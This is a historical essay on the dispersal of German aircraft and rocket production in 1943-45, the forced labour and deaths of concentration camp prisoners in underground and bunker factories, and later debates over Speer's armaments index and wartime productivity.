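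Focke-Wulf's production manager, Hans Schubert, estimated that dispersal raised his firm's costs by 20 to 30 per cent. Each new site needed its own supervisors, first-aid post and fire precautions, and for some the firm had to provide narrow-gauge railways to get workers to the factory. The firm could not duplicate its most specialised machines. Shorter production runs raised costs further, and Milch blamed them for much of the industry's inefficiency.

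Experienced managers were the hardest people to replace. The army had already taken many of them, and a firm that had run one large plant now needed a competent manager at every small one. Inspectors were equally scarce. Saur ordered the Air Ministry's inspection office to stop letting company inspectors approve parts on its behalf, but the office had too few staff to comply and continued the practice. Göring complained that parts from different makers did not always fit and that even the wheels of a landing gear might not match. The aircraft team found no conclusive evidence that production faults of any kind had reduced the performance of German aircraft by more than 5 to 10 per cent.

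Every new workshop also needed jigs and tools. The jig makers were already replacing what the bombs had damaged and could not keep up with the extra demand. The aircraft team thought this shortage helped to explain why output failed to rise as planned in the second half of 1944. Managers tried to get skilled toolmakers back from the armed forces, but failed. Scattered sites also made it almost impossible to introduce a design change efficiently, because a change to one part might require new tools in many towns. The manufacturer Ernst Heinkel was convinced that Saur had taken dispersal much too far.

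Junkers, the largest aircraft company, reported spending about 50 million Reichsmarks (RM) on its moves, enough to pay for about 50 million hours of work at an ordinary worker's wage of about one mark an hour. Junkers also moved engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen, which delayed output by three months.

BMW, which made the FW 190's engine, fared worse. It lost about 400 engines to a raid on its Munich plant in March 1943 and about 200 to another in December. In 1944 the company moved production to a railway tunnel in Alsace, finishing in September, and then had to bring everything back because the Allied armies were approaching. It lost several thousand engines during this period. The investigators could not separate the effects of the move from those of a heavy raid in May, but they were sure that BMW had lost more engines to dispersal than to the earlier bombing.

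Other engine makers dispersed successfully. A raid in July 1944 on a plant at Taucha, near Leipzig, led to the loss of about 800 engines of a type used mainly in bombers. The engine's makers dispersed their work, and by November their output was back at its previous peak. Raids on Büssing, which built engines for the Me 109, had little effect because it too had dispersed. A firm could cope with the disruption of moving if it had reserves of engines and time to settle at the new site, but BMW had neither.

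### The estimate of 18,500 lost aircraft

The Bombing Survey's estimate of about 18,500 aircraft in lost production includes output lost because of dispersal. Of these, 11,662 were single-engine fighters and 2,691 were twin-engine fighters. The industry reported building about 53,000 aircraft from July 1943 to December 1944, about a quarter fewer than the official plans called for.

The aircraft team attributed roughly half of the loss to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that came with it. Dispersal would then have reduced output by about 500 aircraft a month. The even split is only the team's best guess, since a raid and the move that followed often reduced output at the same time. The team still thought the industry would probably have lost as many aircraft, or more, if it had not dispersed. This seems plausible for Focke-Wulf, whose scattered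 shops restored its output quickly in the summer of 1944, but nobody could measure what would have happened to the industry as a whole.

The team constructed a single line of planned output by joining parts of successive official programmes, so its estimate of lost output depends heavily on which programme it used for each month. In January 1945, the month after the estimate ends, the industry built 2,509 single-engine fighters. That was 261 fewer than the December 1943 programme required, 1,116 fewer than the December 1944 programme and 2,241 fewer than the July 1944 programme.

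Focke-Wulf's figures raise the same problem. The firm delivered 3,026 fighters in 1944 against a plan of 4,125, and the investigators counted the shortfall of 1,099 as aircraft denied to the Luftwaffe. But the firm estimated its own capacity at 300 a month, or 3,600 a year, which would reduce the loss to 574. That estimate may have been too low, since the firm built 367 in August. Frydag told the Bombing Survey that the industry could have met its programmes without the bombing, but his own committee had helped draw them up.

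The estimate is most credible up to the summer of 1944, before the production plans became unrealistic. Output had matched the plans closely until the raids of late 1943. In the later months, the failing railways also delayed parts that the factories had already made.

### Factories in the forest

The aircraft team considered factories hidden in woods to be in many ways Germany's most successful form of dispersal, but the Germans built only a few, and these were ready only in the last months of the war. Messerschmitt, which had already tried ordinary dispersal and underground plants, built more than a dozen in southern Germany, including Kuno I in a pine forest. They were mainly for its new jet fighter, the Me 262. According to falkeeins' *Waldwerke* (2010), a blog article on these plants, another forest site at Cham-Michelsdorf in Bavaria built the latest version of the Me 109.

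The plant at Horgau stood beside the motorway about seven miles west of Augsburg. It had 21 wooden buildings with about 25,000 square feet of floor space in total. Seven of them were barracks where workers lived. The wing shop was 300 feet long and 50 feet wide. Messerschmitt painted the roofs green, and the treetops met above them, so the buildings were invisible from the air. The plant's 845 workers assembled wings, nose sections and tail sections for the Me 262 in two shifts. Workers at another forest plant nearby put the aircraft together, and pilots used the motorway as a runway for test flights.

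Wooden buildings were cheap and quick to put up. At the Bombing Survey's request, Messerschmitt officials compared a forest factory at Gauting with an underground plant at Kematen:

| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned production space | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
| Production space achieved | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Planned building time | 2 months | 8 months |
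| Actual building time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | RM 700,000 | RM 4,076,000 |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Gauting cost about RM 12 per square foot of production space, and Kematen cost about RM 151, nearly thirteen times as much. Kematen's figure is somewhat inflated because it was unfinished, but even at its planned size, with no further spending, it would have cost RM 91 per square foot.

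The underground plant's advantage was that work could continue during air raids. For someone on a 72-hour week, losing 50 hours a month meant losing about a sixth of their working time. The lost time presumably came from air-raid alerts, since the bombers never attacked the forest factories. Even with that loss, Gauting would still have had the equivalent of about 1,000 full-time workers, compared with 729 at Kematen, and it was ready at least eight months sooner.

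The Allies came close to finding some of these plants. Photographs showed that the Germans were using the motorways as runways, and Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s parked half hidden along them. American bombers also attacked Messerschmitt targets at Leipheim and Schwäbisch Hall, which both had forest factories nearby. But Gilbert reports that no photograph revealed the workshops. The wooden buildings would have burned easily if the Allies had found them, so their safety depended entirely on concealment. The workshops were also too small to build much more than fighters and fighter parts, and they relied on deliveries from elsewhere.

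### What the Allies could no longer see

German officials told the Bombing Survey that they were amazed by how much the Allies had known about the large factories. After dispersal, Allied analysts could seldom identify more than the outlines of any company's network, and at times they knew very little about some parts of the industry. Reconnaissance pilots might have found the small sites by flying low, but German fighters and anti-aircraft guns usually made this too dangerous. Allied files on Focke-Wulf described its main buildings accurately but omitted Sommerfeld, the town from which the firm controlled all its production.

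The aircraft team later compared Allied estimates of single-engine fighter output with the records of the German Air Ministry. The figures are monthly averages:

| Period | Allied estimate | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1941 | 325 | 244 |
| Second half of 1941 | 360 | 232 |
| First half of 1942 | 410 | 323 |
| Second half of 1942 | 435 | 434 |
| First half of 1943 | 595 | 753 |
| Second half of 1943 | 645 | 851 |
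| First half of 1944 | 655 | 1,581 |

The analysts overestimated fighter output early in the war and were almost exactly right in late 1942. In the first half of 1944, their estimate hardly changed while true output nearly doubled, so they missed almost three in five fighters. For the whole of 1944, they predicted 22,440 aircraft of all types, but the Luftwaffe accepted 39,807.

Dispersal can explain only part of this error. The analysts were already underestimating output in 1943, when most of the factories had not yet moved, and the aircraft team thought Allied intelligence remained reasonably good for a month or two after the general order. The bigger mistake was judging plants by their ruined roofs. Dispersal made that mistake harder to correct, because photographs of the old plants no longer showed where much of the work was done.

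Gilbert wondered whether the Allies would have landed in Normandy on schedule if they had known how many fighters Germany was building. The threat was probably smaller than the output figures suggested, since German air generals said after the war that the Luftwaffe had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the landings.

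## Underground and bunker factories and the prisoners who built them

By mid-1944 the German government was trying to bring aircraft production together again, this time in mines, tunnels and concrete bunkers that bombs could not penetrate. Most of these factories were unfinished when the war ended. Among the largest, only Mittelwerk, a rocket factory in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany, made finished weapons in quantity. Concentration camp prisoners did much of the digging and building, and some 30,000 of them died in the camps around Nordhausen and around two bunker sites in Bavaria.

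### Why most sites came too late

Hitler seems to have seen one difficulty of dispersal, its dependence on railways, before the general order to disperse, although the Bombing Survey treats the return to large factories as a reaction to such difficulties. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 2*, Xaver Dorsch, the head of the Todt Organisation, testified at Milch's trial in February 1947 that he had shown Hitler plans for bombproof concrete factories in about August 1943. Dorsch said Hitler wanted each factory to build fighters from start to finish, because attacks on the railways might prevent parts made in separate places from being brought together.

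Göring liked the plan too, but Speer objected that the Todt Organisation built almost entirely outside Germany, and the work went to a rival construction committee. About eight months later Hitler summoned Dorsch and asked what had happened to the factories. He then told the Todt Organisation to take over, and on 21 April 1944 he ordered six factories. Dorsch found that the committee had started work at three sites, and he closed one because it was so unsuitable. He was on bad terms with Speer and may have exaggerated the delay, but crews did not begin clearing the ground for the two largest bunkers until May.

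Rocket production had moved underground sooner than aircraft production. The RAF bombed the rocket research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in August 1943, and the first prisoners reached the Nordhausen tunnels within two weeks. Aircraft firms had to wait until February 1944, when the government set up an agency to find mines, railway tunnels and old fortifications for them. Industrialists thought such places unsuitable for manufacturing, but by then they were losing so many hours to air-raid alerts that they accepted them. The state paid for the conversions, giving priority to rockets, then jet engines, then engines for other fighters, then the fighters themselves.

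That left the aircraft makers little more than a year to prepare a site, move the machines and start work. Messerschmitt planned to build the Me 262 jet entirely underground in Germany's largest underground production complex, in converted mines at Kahla and Kammsdorf, near Weimar. The company had installed all the tools and expected to start production in March 1945 and reach 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of the year. Production had scarcely begun when the war ended in May.

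The table compares Mittelwerk with the two big bunkers, at Mühldorf and Kaufering in Bavaria, and with Goldfisch, an engine-parts factory in a gypsum mine. The figures for the bunkers count all the prisoners sent there, many of whom died before others arrived.

| | Mittelwerk | Goldfisch | Mühldorf | Kaufering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable area | 1.2 million sq ft | 500,000 sq ft | 1 million sq ft planned | 1 million sq ft planned, later reduced |
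| Workforce | About 9,100 on rockets and flying bombs | 7,000 planned | 8,300 prisoners, plus other workers | About 23,000 prisoners, plus other workers |
| Building time | 4 months to first assembly, 12 to full production | From March 1944, never finished | From May 1944, never finished | From May 1944, never finished |
| Planned output | 900 V-2 rockets a month | Parts for Daimler-Benz's main engine plant | Equipment for the Me 262 | Me 262 jets |
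| Actual output | About 620 V-2s a month from September 1944 | Parts for a plant that built at most 700 engines a month | None | None |

### How the SS and Speer's ministry divided the work

According to the prosecution at Milch's trial before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the Fighter Staff drew workers from three sources: the national labour office under Fritz Sauckel, direct recruitment in the occupied countries, and the concentration camps. The SS ran the camps through its Economic and Administrative Main Office, headed by Oswald Pohl. Hans Kammler, an engineer and SS general, was in charge of the office's construction work.

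Speer's ministry and the SS first worked together on this scale at Nordhausen. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, chose Kammler to direct the work of converting the tunnels, and on 21 September 1943 Speer's ministry founded a state company, also called Mittelwerk, to assemble the rockets. The Bombing Survey describes the company as under the immediate direction of the SS, but the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* says that it formally remained under the control of Speer's ministry, although Kammler was the decisive figure throughout. The ministry therefore ran the factory, and the SS supplied and guarded the prisoners.

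In March 1944 the Fighter Staff extended this arrangement to the aircraft industry, and Kammler led a special staff for underground building. The SS ran at least 25 projects through four regional offices, according to Shepherd's *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*. More than a third of all camp prisoners fit for work were soon moving industry underground, according to Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *The Jägerstab*.

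The Todt Organisation managed construction of the concrete bunkers, and it too got prisoners from the SS. The Bundeswehr's *Weingut II Memorial Site*, a guide to the Kaufering bunker, reproduces some of the correspondence. Göring asked Himmler for as many prisoners as possible because they had proved "very useful". On 24 May 1944 Pohl reported that about half of the Hungarian Jews arriving at Auschwitz who were able to work were women, and asked Himmler whether he could send the women to Todt building sites. Himmler agreed three days later. Dorsch testified that Hitler had approved the use of Hungarian Jews and that an official on the Fighter Staff had arranged the details. He said he did not know where they had come from because he had not concerned himself with it.

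### The rocket factory at Nordhausen

Mittelwerk could start early because much of the digging was already done. Work on the tunnels had begun in 1936, and the state had used them to store fuel. Two parallel main tunnels, each more than a mile long, ran through a mountain under 140 to 200 feet of rock, with nearly 50 cross-tunnels between them like the rungs of a ladder. Workers made parts in the cross-tunnels and fed them to an assembly line in one of the main tunnels. Railway tracks ran inside, so crews could load the finished weapons out of sight. One of the main tunnels did not yet reach the far side of the mountain, and prisoners had to blast through the remaining rock, although the Bombing Survey thought the tunnels had needed only minor changes.

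Assembly of the V-2, a ballistic missile 45 feet long, began at the end of December 1943. Hitler had wanted 2,000 a month, but the target later fell to 900. According to the records of Speer's ministry, Germany built 5,951 V-2s, nearly all of them at Mittelwerk, and about 620 a month between September 1944 and March 1945. In June 1944 Hitler cut the programme to 156 a month because most of the rockets were bursting in the air before they reached their targets. Later, sheet metal and rocket fuel were scarce. Bombing was not the main reason output fell short, though the Bombing Survey estimated that it reduced the output of V-weapons by about 20 per cent by damaging steel mills and railways.

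Workers in a single large factory could also get faster with practice, which was much harder in scattered shops with short production runs. Georg Rickhey, Mittelwerk's general director, estimated that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 hours of work and the thousandth 7,500. From the summer of 1944 Mittelwerk also assembled the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a bomb and took about 800 hours to build.

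Junkers took over the northern part of the tunnels in the late spring of 1944 and called its section the Nordwerk. There it made its newest piston engine and the jet engine for the Me 262. Junkers recovered from the three-month delay, and its total engine output reached a record in December 1944. It used very few camp prisoners and brought in civilian forced labourers instead.

The rocket lines employed about 3,100 Germans and 6,000 prisoners. Prisoners died so fast that the factory constantly had to replace them, which made it hard to maintain standards. The Bombing Survey noted that saboteurs could easily ruin the V-2's delicate controls by letting in dust. The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum thinks sabotage does not explain the rocket's many failures, since the design was full of faults.

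### The camps at Mittelbau-Dora

The SS brought the first 107 prisoners to Nordhausen from the Buchenwald concentration camp on 28 August 1943 and called the new camp Dora. Kammler put off building barracks because building them would have taken labour away from the tunnels, so thousands of prisoners lived underground, some without seeing daylight for months. They slept in bunks four levels high, close to where others were still blasting rock. Their only toilets were oil barrels cut in half. Water was short, the air was full of dust and fumes, and the prisoners did heavy labour for 12 hours a day.

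Registered deaths rose from five in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944, when more than 5 per cent of the camp died. The SS also sent away 3,000 prisoners who were too ill to work. Counting them, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the death toll at nearly 6,000 by the beginning of April. The Bombing Survey estimated that the V-2 later killed about 2,700 people in the London area, so preparing the factory killed more than twice as many people as its rockets did there.

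Conditions at Dora improved in the spring, when most of the prisoners moved into barracks. The SS now put those with technical skills on the assembly line, and the company wanted to keep these workers alive. The SS sent others to harsher camps nearby, such as Ellrich, and made them dig new tunnels. The historian Jens-Christian Wagner calls this system "mobile selection", because the SS moved prisoners to worse places as they weakened, until they died. German employees still abused the assembly workers, and in June 1944 the company had to forbid its staff to beat prisoners or stab them with sharp instruments.

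By March 1945 the camps around Nordhausen, which the SS had grouped under the name Mittelbau, held about 40,000 prisoners. Fewer than 6,000 of them worked in production, and most of the rest were building factories. Wagner therefore thinks historians have exaggerated Mittelbau's importance as a centre of weapons production. Apart from the V-1 and V-2, it produced very few weapons.

The SS emptied the camps in early April as American troops approached, and Wagner estimates that more than 8,000 prisoners died on the marches and trains. At the village of Gardelegen, guards and their helpers shut 1,016 people in a barn and set it on fire. In all, the SS sent about 60,000 people to Mittelbau. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *History of the concentration camp* conservatively estimates that at least 20,000 of them died.

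### The concrete bunkers at Mühldorf and Kaufering

Each bunker was to be a long concrete vault, partly sunk into the ground, with several floors of workshops. The original plan called for a vault about 1,300 feet long and 280 feet wide. Crews first built a tunnel along the site and heaped gravel over it. They poured the concrete arch over the gravel, which supported the arch while it set. Then they removed the gravel through the tunnel, used it to make more concrete, and fitted the floors inside. The method saved timber and steel supports and let crews extend the vault one segment at a time.

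The Mühldorf bunker was supposed to have a roof 16 feet thick and be ready within a few months, according to Förderverein Geschichtszentrum Mühldorf's *Everyday Life* (2019). A company set up to run it planned to rent space to 42 firms, including AEG and Siemens. In December 1944 the company's advisory board, which included senior managers from both firms, toured the building site and the camps. At the end of March 1945 the bunker was still unfinished, and officials were discussing whether to make synthetic rubber there instead.

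The planners first wanted to make whole aircraft at Kaufering, including the engines. In the autumn of 1944 they gave the bunker to Messerschmitt for the Me 262. BMW was to supply the jet engines from Munich, so they shortened the building to about 985 feet. This saved building work, but the factory would again have depended on deliveries from outside, which Hitler had wanted to avoid.

Accounts differ on how much the builders finished. The Bombing Survey estimated that both bunkers were about 50 per cent complete. In testimony published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, however, Dorsch told the court that Kaufering was about three-quarters complete and that workers were installing machines at one end. According to the Bundeswehr's guide, crews had built 765 feet by 21 April 1945, or 78 per cent of the shortened length. Dorsch was therefore probably right about the shell, but much of the interior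 was unfinished.

Repairs to the bombed fuel plants took priority from May 1944, so the bunker sites were constantly short of workers. Planners thought the bunkers around Kaufering alone needed 22,000, but Dorsch estimated that all the bunker sites together had perhaps 12,000 to 15,000. He never got enough workers to build the other factories Hitler had ordered, and the Todt Organisation abandoned two more bunkers near Kaufering at the turn of the year.

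Weak and starving prisoners carried 110-pound sacks of cement to the mixers. Many of those at Mühldorf lived in damp, overcrowded huts dug about three feet into the ground. They got a piece of bread and substitute coffee in the morning, and thin soup later in the day. The building site had no toilets until a typhoid epidemic broke out, according to Holocaust Matters' *Muhldorf Camp Overview*.

Nearly 4,000 of Mühldorf's 8,300 prisoners died. Förderverein Geschichtszentrum Mühldorf gives an average survival time of 80 days, presumably counting just those who died. Pohl had said that the SS should use up the working strength of Jewish prisoners within three months. At Kaufering the SS recorded 6,334 deaths among about 23,000 prisoners and sent some 2,700 people it judged unfit for work to Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen. The true toll is higher, since the recorded deaths leave out these people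 and those who died on the final marches.

### What the courts found and what Speer admitted

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Speer of war crimes and crimes against humanity in 1946. The judges found that he had known Sauckel would meet his demands for labour with foreigners forced to work, and that he had used camp prisoners in industries under his control. They accepted that he had not directly administered the cruelty to these workers, although he knew of it.

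An American court at Nuremberg convicted Milch in 1947, in part for his role in forced labour, and sentenced him to life imprisonment, later reduced to 15 years. The prosecution had presented him as the man who conceived the Fighter Staff. Dorsch tried to play down Milch's role by calling him the staff's "breakfast director", but conceded that this was perhaps a little exaggerated.

Speer visited the Nordhausen tunnels on 10 December 1943 and wrote to Kammler a week later to congratulate him on the speed of the conversion. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* (1970), he called the prisoners' conditions barbarous and said he had arranged barracks and better food. If he did, the help came slowly. At the end of January, 8,000 to 10,000 prisoners were still living underground, and the death rate stayed very high until the spring.

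At Nuremberg Speer accepted a share of responsibility for the regime's crimes, but for the rest of his life he publicly denied knowing about the murder of the Jews. In a private letter of 1971, made public in 2007, he admitted being present in October 1943 when Himmler spoke of it openly to Nazi leaders at Posen.

American military courts at Dachau tried some of the people who had run the camps and building sites. The 14 defendants in the Mühldorf trial of 1947 included SS men, Todt officials and employees of the building company Polensky & Zöllner. The court sentenced five to death, and one was executed. The managers who had demanded the labour often escaped punishment. Later in 1947 another court acquitted Rickhey, Mittelwerk's general director, because the trial dealt narrowly with the mistreatment of individual prisoners.

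### What rock and concrete did not protect

Daimler-Benz moved the machine shop of its main engine plant, at Genshagen near Berlin, to the Goldfisch mine near Heidelberg. Crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods made there were to go back to Genshagen for assembly. The first 500 prisoners arrived from Dachau in mid-March 1944 to enlarge the mine, according to Battlefields WW2's *Flugmotorenwerk Goldfisch*. TracesOfWar's *Museum Camp Neckarelz* puts the number of prisoners who worked there over the following year at about 10,000.

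The mine's entrance was 100 feet up a hillside, and workers could reach it only by a primitive road. Builders had to dig a second entrance because the first was too small for the flow of people and materials, and they did not finish the goods lift until the beginning of 1945. They never finished the separate water supply. They also planned an underground power station but never built it, so the mine shared the local electricity network, which failed whenever bombs damaged the power stations.

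Work inside was miserable and often dangerous. The damp air harmed the machine tools. Managers ventilated the tunnels with unheated air, and many workers fell ill in the draughts. Loose rock fell in one tunnel, killing workers and damaging machines. Conditions depended heavily on the mine. Büssing moved part of its engine production into a salt mine, where poor ventilation rusted its precision tools. In another salt mine, at Tarthun near Magdeburg, the walls absorbed moisture and Junkers had no complaints about the working space. The difficulty there was the small lift, which had to carry 2,400 workers to and from a level 1,600 feet down.

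The Bombing Survey attributes Genshagen's poor recovery from a raid in July 1944 to the engine plant's awkward arrangement with Goldfisch. It says that output of the Me 109's engine reached only 70 per cent of its earlier rate. The plant's total output, which includes other engines, fell proportionally more, from about 1,200 a month between May and July to no more than 700 in any month for the rest of the year.

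On 23 March 1945 American heavy bombers attacked a railway bridge near the mine. Some bombs fell on the hill above the tunnels and only shook loose a few rocks. But the raid damaged the power cables, the main waterworks, the access road and the railway. Low-flying aircraft were also attacking local roads and trains. Work became impossible that spring, although the factory itself was almost undamaged.

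Mittelwerk was better protected because it had railway tracks inside and did its own final assembly. But its electricity came from stations about ten miles away, and a single factory at Jenbach in Austria made the pumps for all the V-2s. The Allies did not attack the power stations or the Jenbach factory, whose importance they had not discovered. Mittelwerk produced rockets until the end of March 1945, by which time the failure of the railways was already preventing it from delivering its weapons.

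The managers of Goldfisch told the Bombing Survey that to keep working during air attacks, a plant like theirs would have needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry. It would also have needed to assemble complete engines on site and have underground transport for workers and materials. Without all this, they concluded, working underground was "a hopeless undertaking".

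## What the 1944 output peak measured and what caused it

Most of the underground factories were still unfinished when German output peaked in 1944, so that output came from ordinary factories and the workshops to which firms had dispersed. The usual measure of the peak is the monthly armaments index calculated by Speer's ministry. It reached 322 in July 1944, with the average for January and February 1942 set at 100.

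Output of different weapons peaked in different months. Tank output peaked in December 1944 at almost six times its early 1942 level. The Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* puts the peak in fighter acceptances at 3,375 in September, but *The Wages of Destruction* gives a figure of just under 2,900 fighters for that month. Total aircraft output had peaked in July.

### How far the index exaggerated

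*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) describes several ways the index made Speer's record look better than it was. His officials deliberately chose a base period in which output was low. The index then jumped from 97 in February 1942 to 129 in March, when Speer had been in office only a few weeks and his reforms could hardly have taken effect. Output in July 1944 was more than three times the base level, but only two and a half times the March level. However, the base was not unusually low compared with 1941, when the index averaged 98. Leaving out the years before Speer was a bigger distortion, because ammunition output had already been 78 per cent above the base level in July 1940.

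The index also included weapons made in occupied countries. In occupied Poland, production for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. But Tooze calculates that France, Belgium, the Netherlands, occupied Poland and three other territories supplied only 9.3 per cent of German armaments in 1943. If they had supplied nothing in early 1942 and 9.3 per cent in July 1944, output within Germany would still have risen to about 292 on the index. The records of the Bombing Survey's aircraft team also suggest that foreign production explains little of the growth. Plants outside Germany built 897 aircraft in 1941 and 3,322 in 1944, but their share of the total rose only from 7.6 to 8.3 per cent.

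The ministry also counted old equipment that workshops had merely repaired. Budraß and colleagues do not estimate how much this added, but they note that the repair department at Junkers was booming in 1942-43.

Speer used the figures as propaganda. In June 1944 he gave 300 arms industry leaders at Linz a three-hour talk, with slides and graphs of his ministry's achievements. In August he told the Nazi regional leaders that July's output was the highest on record. According to Tooze, he ensured this by adding the output he expected in the first week of August. If the July index also included that output, the August index was presumably too low. The average for the two months was about 310, still higher than in any earlier month. Output therefore did peak in the summer of 1944, though it had probably risen less than the index implies.

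### Aircraft by number and by weight

The number of aircraft accepted by the Luftwaffe rose from 15,556 in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, but the average aircraft became much smaller. According to the Bombing Survey's aircraft team, the airframe of an Me 109 fighter weighed 2,600 pounds, that of a Ju 88 bomber 12,000 and that of the heavy He 177 bomber 24,000. A factory that switched from building 100 Ju 88s a month to building the same weight of Me 109 airframes would have made about 460 aircraft a month. Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg made such a switch in 1944, when the government ordered it to stop building the He 177 and assemble FW 190 fighters, whose airframes weighed about a seventh as much.

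Fighters made up 18 per cent of the airframe weight produced in December 1942 and 72 per cent two years later. Counting aircraft therefore exaggerates the growth in output over those years. Measuring by weight probably understates it, because a pound of fighter usually takes more work to build than a pound of bomber. The choice of measure matters much less for the spring of 1944, when output roughly doubled by either one.

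The index valued most weapons at their 1943 prices but measured aircraft by weight, so the switch to fighters did not inflate it. Between February and July 1944 the index rose from 231 to 322. Tooze attributes two thirds of the increase to aircraft, which leaves about 30 points for all other weapons.

### Where the aircraft went

Combat losses could explain where most of the new fighters went in early 1944. The factories delivered 1,315 single-engine fighters in January, and Allied airmen claimed to have destroyed 1,115 fighters that month, though such claims were often too high. The Luftwaffe lost 43 per cent of its fighters in April, about half in May and about half again in June, according to Tooze. Between January and the end of May it lost as many fighter pilots, killed or disabled, as it had at the start of the year. Factories could replace aircraft much faster than the Luftwaffe could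 train pilots. On the day of the Normandy landings, German aircraft flew 275 sorties in the west, compared with 14,000 by the Allies.

Combat cannot explain what happened to the much larger fighter deliveries of late summer. The Bombing Survey studied the question and found "no clear answer". It was sure only that a minority of the fighters had appeared in combat. The others might have crashed on the way to their units, burned on airfields or stood idle for lack of fuel and pilots, and some might never have been built. The German air generals disagreed about it as much as the investigators did.

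The historian Phillips O'Brien stresses losses outside combat. His *How the War was Won* (2015) charts German aircraft lost or damaged between 1939 and 1944 in non-operational flying, which includes training and delivery flights. Such losses would help explain how a fighter could leave the factory and never reach combat. They also make acceptances a poor guide to fighting strength.

### Speer's reforms

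The argument that Speer caused the rise in output relies heavily on an apparent jump in output per worker. Between January 1942 and July 1944 armaments output tripled, while the number of people making arms in Germany grew by only 30 per cent, so each worker seemed to be producing more than twice as much. Rolf Wagenführ, the statistician who published these estimates after the war, admitted that they probably overstated the gain, because some of the output came from occupied countries.

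Historians including Richard Overy have attributed the gain largely to Speer's reforms. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, restricted design changes and stopped firms from polishing and lacquering parts for no military benefit. It also set up committees that required the best firms to share their methods with the others. The economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was the one great success of the German war economy.

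Overy doubted that firms would have cut costs under the old cost-plus contracts, in which the state paid a firm whatever a weapon had cost to make, plus a percentage as profit. If a tank cost RM 100,000 and the percentage was five, the firm would earn RM 5,000. Cutting the cost to RM 80,000 would reduce its profit to RM 4,000. At a fixed price of RM 105,000, the same saving would raise its profit from RM 5,000 to RM 25,000. In May 1942 the government ordered a general change to fixed prices.

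These reforms cannot explain most of the growth in aircraft production, which made up about 40 per cent of armaments output and remained under Milch until 1944. Tank production is better evidence of Speer's influence, because his ministry controlled it and it grew the most. But according to the ministry's confidential diary, cited by Tooze, tank output held up under bombing in 1943 partly because Speer could supply extra steel from "secret sources" unknown even to the Central Planning Board. Some of his success therefore came from giving favoured programmes more materials at the expense of others.

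### Idle machines and missing workers

The Bombing Survey instead concluded that the increase under Speer mainly showed how little of their industry the Germans had mobilised before 1942. The aircraft firms had spare plant, but company audits suggest they did not have spare workers. The effective working week at Junkers was already 53 hours in 1938-39 and rose to 58 in 1940-41, whereas the Survey's aircraft team reported a 40-hour week across the industry at about the time the war began.

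The armed forces had drafted 5.6 million Germans by 1940 and 12.4 million by 1944. Firms found it hard to replace these men with German women. At one Arado plant, 74 per cent of the female manual workers left in 1940. The auditors gave no reason, but Budraß and colleagues suggest bad working conditions or the allowances for soldiers' wives, which could reach 85 per cent of the husband's former wage. They also point out that Germany's heavy investment in arms production in 1940 and 1941 is hard to reconcile with the idea that its leaders were planning only for short wars.

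Much of the plant stood idle at night because nobody was available for a second shift. The firms solved this mainly with foreigners and prisoners. At Heinkel's Oranienburg plant, concentration camp prisoners made up 11 per cent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944. Heinkel's reliance on prisoners was exceptional, but by September 1943 more than a third of all employees at Junkers were foreign civilians. During 1943 the Air Ministry obtained 560,000 additional workers for the industry. The Survey was right that Germany had unused capacity, but using it required forced labour on an enormous scale.

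### What the auditors found in the aircraft firms

The audits come from a state-owned company that inspected firms in which the government had a stake. Budraß and colleagues combined them with the surviving files of one more firm to study seven companies that made up about half of the aircraft industry. Most of the seven built the Ju 88 bomber or parts of it.

These firms had grown fastest before Speer took office. Up to 1941 their plant and equipment expanded by an average of 18.3 per cent a year and their manual workforce by 24.5 per cent. Output per worker rose by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 per cent in 1940 and 6 per cent in 1941, but by only about 3.5 per cent a year in 1942 and 1943. In total, it rose by 59 per cent in the four years before Speer and 7 per cent in the next two.

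The economists attribute the early gains to learning by doing. In a typical learning curve, the work needed for each aircraft falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number built doubles. If it falls by a fifth each time, the thousandth aircraft, after about ten doublings, takes about 11 per cent as much work as the first. The Ju 88 followed this pattern. Three firms needed an average of 100,000 working hours per aircraft in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. By the end of the 1942-43 financial year, Junkers needed about 7,000.

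Individual workers could not have done most of this learning, because few stayed long enough. Each year Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees, and about 40 per cent were new. Managers seem to have learned instead, by improving how the factory worked. Siebel, a smaller firm, introduced assembly lines and cut the average number of workers needed for the final assembly of each Ju 88 from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943.

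Managers also had a reason to cut costs. The Air Ministry had adopted fixed prices for its production contracts in spring 1937, five years before Speer's reform. It set a price for each batch of aircraft, and a firm that built them more cheaply could keep the difference until its profit reached about 10 per cent of sales. The ministry then used the lower costs to set the next price. Junkers faced only three price cuts over two years, so it had months to profit from each improvement. The ministry sometimes weakened the incentive by taking profits back. In 1940 it cut Arado's profit from 13.5 to 9 per cent of sales.

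The Bombing Survey's aircraft report describes most contracts as cost-plus. The ministry's letters from 1937 are better evidence of the terms for series-production contracts. The ministry kept cost-plus terms for prototypes and repairs, which might explain why the two sources differ.

The audits are weaker evidence that productivity growth slowed after 1941. Budraß and colleagues measured output at current prices, and aircraft prices were falling, so the figures understate the real gains. Junkers cut the total cost of a Ju 88 by a third between 1940-41 and 1942-43, and the hours needed to build each plane fell by more than half after August 1941. Longer working weeks offset only part of this bias. Firms therefore seem to have kept learning well into Speer's time as minister, although Milch was still in charge of them.

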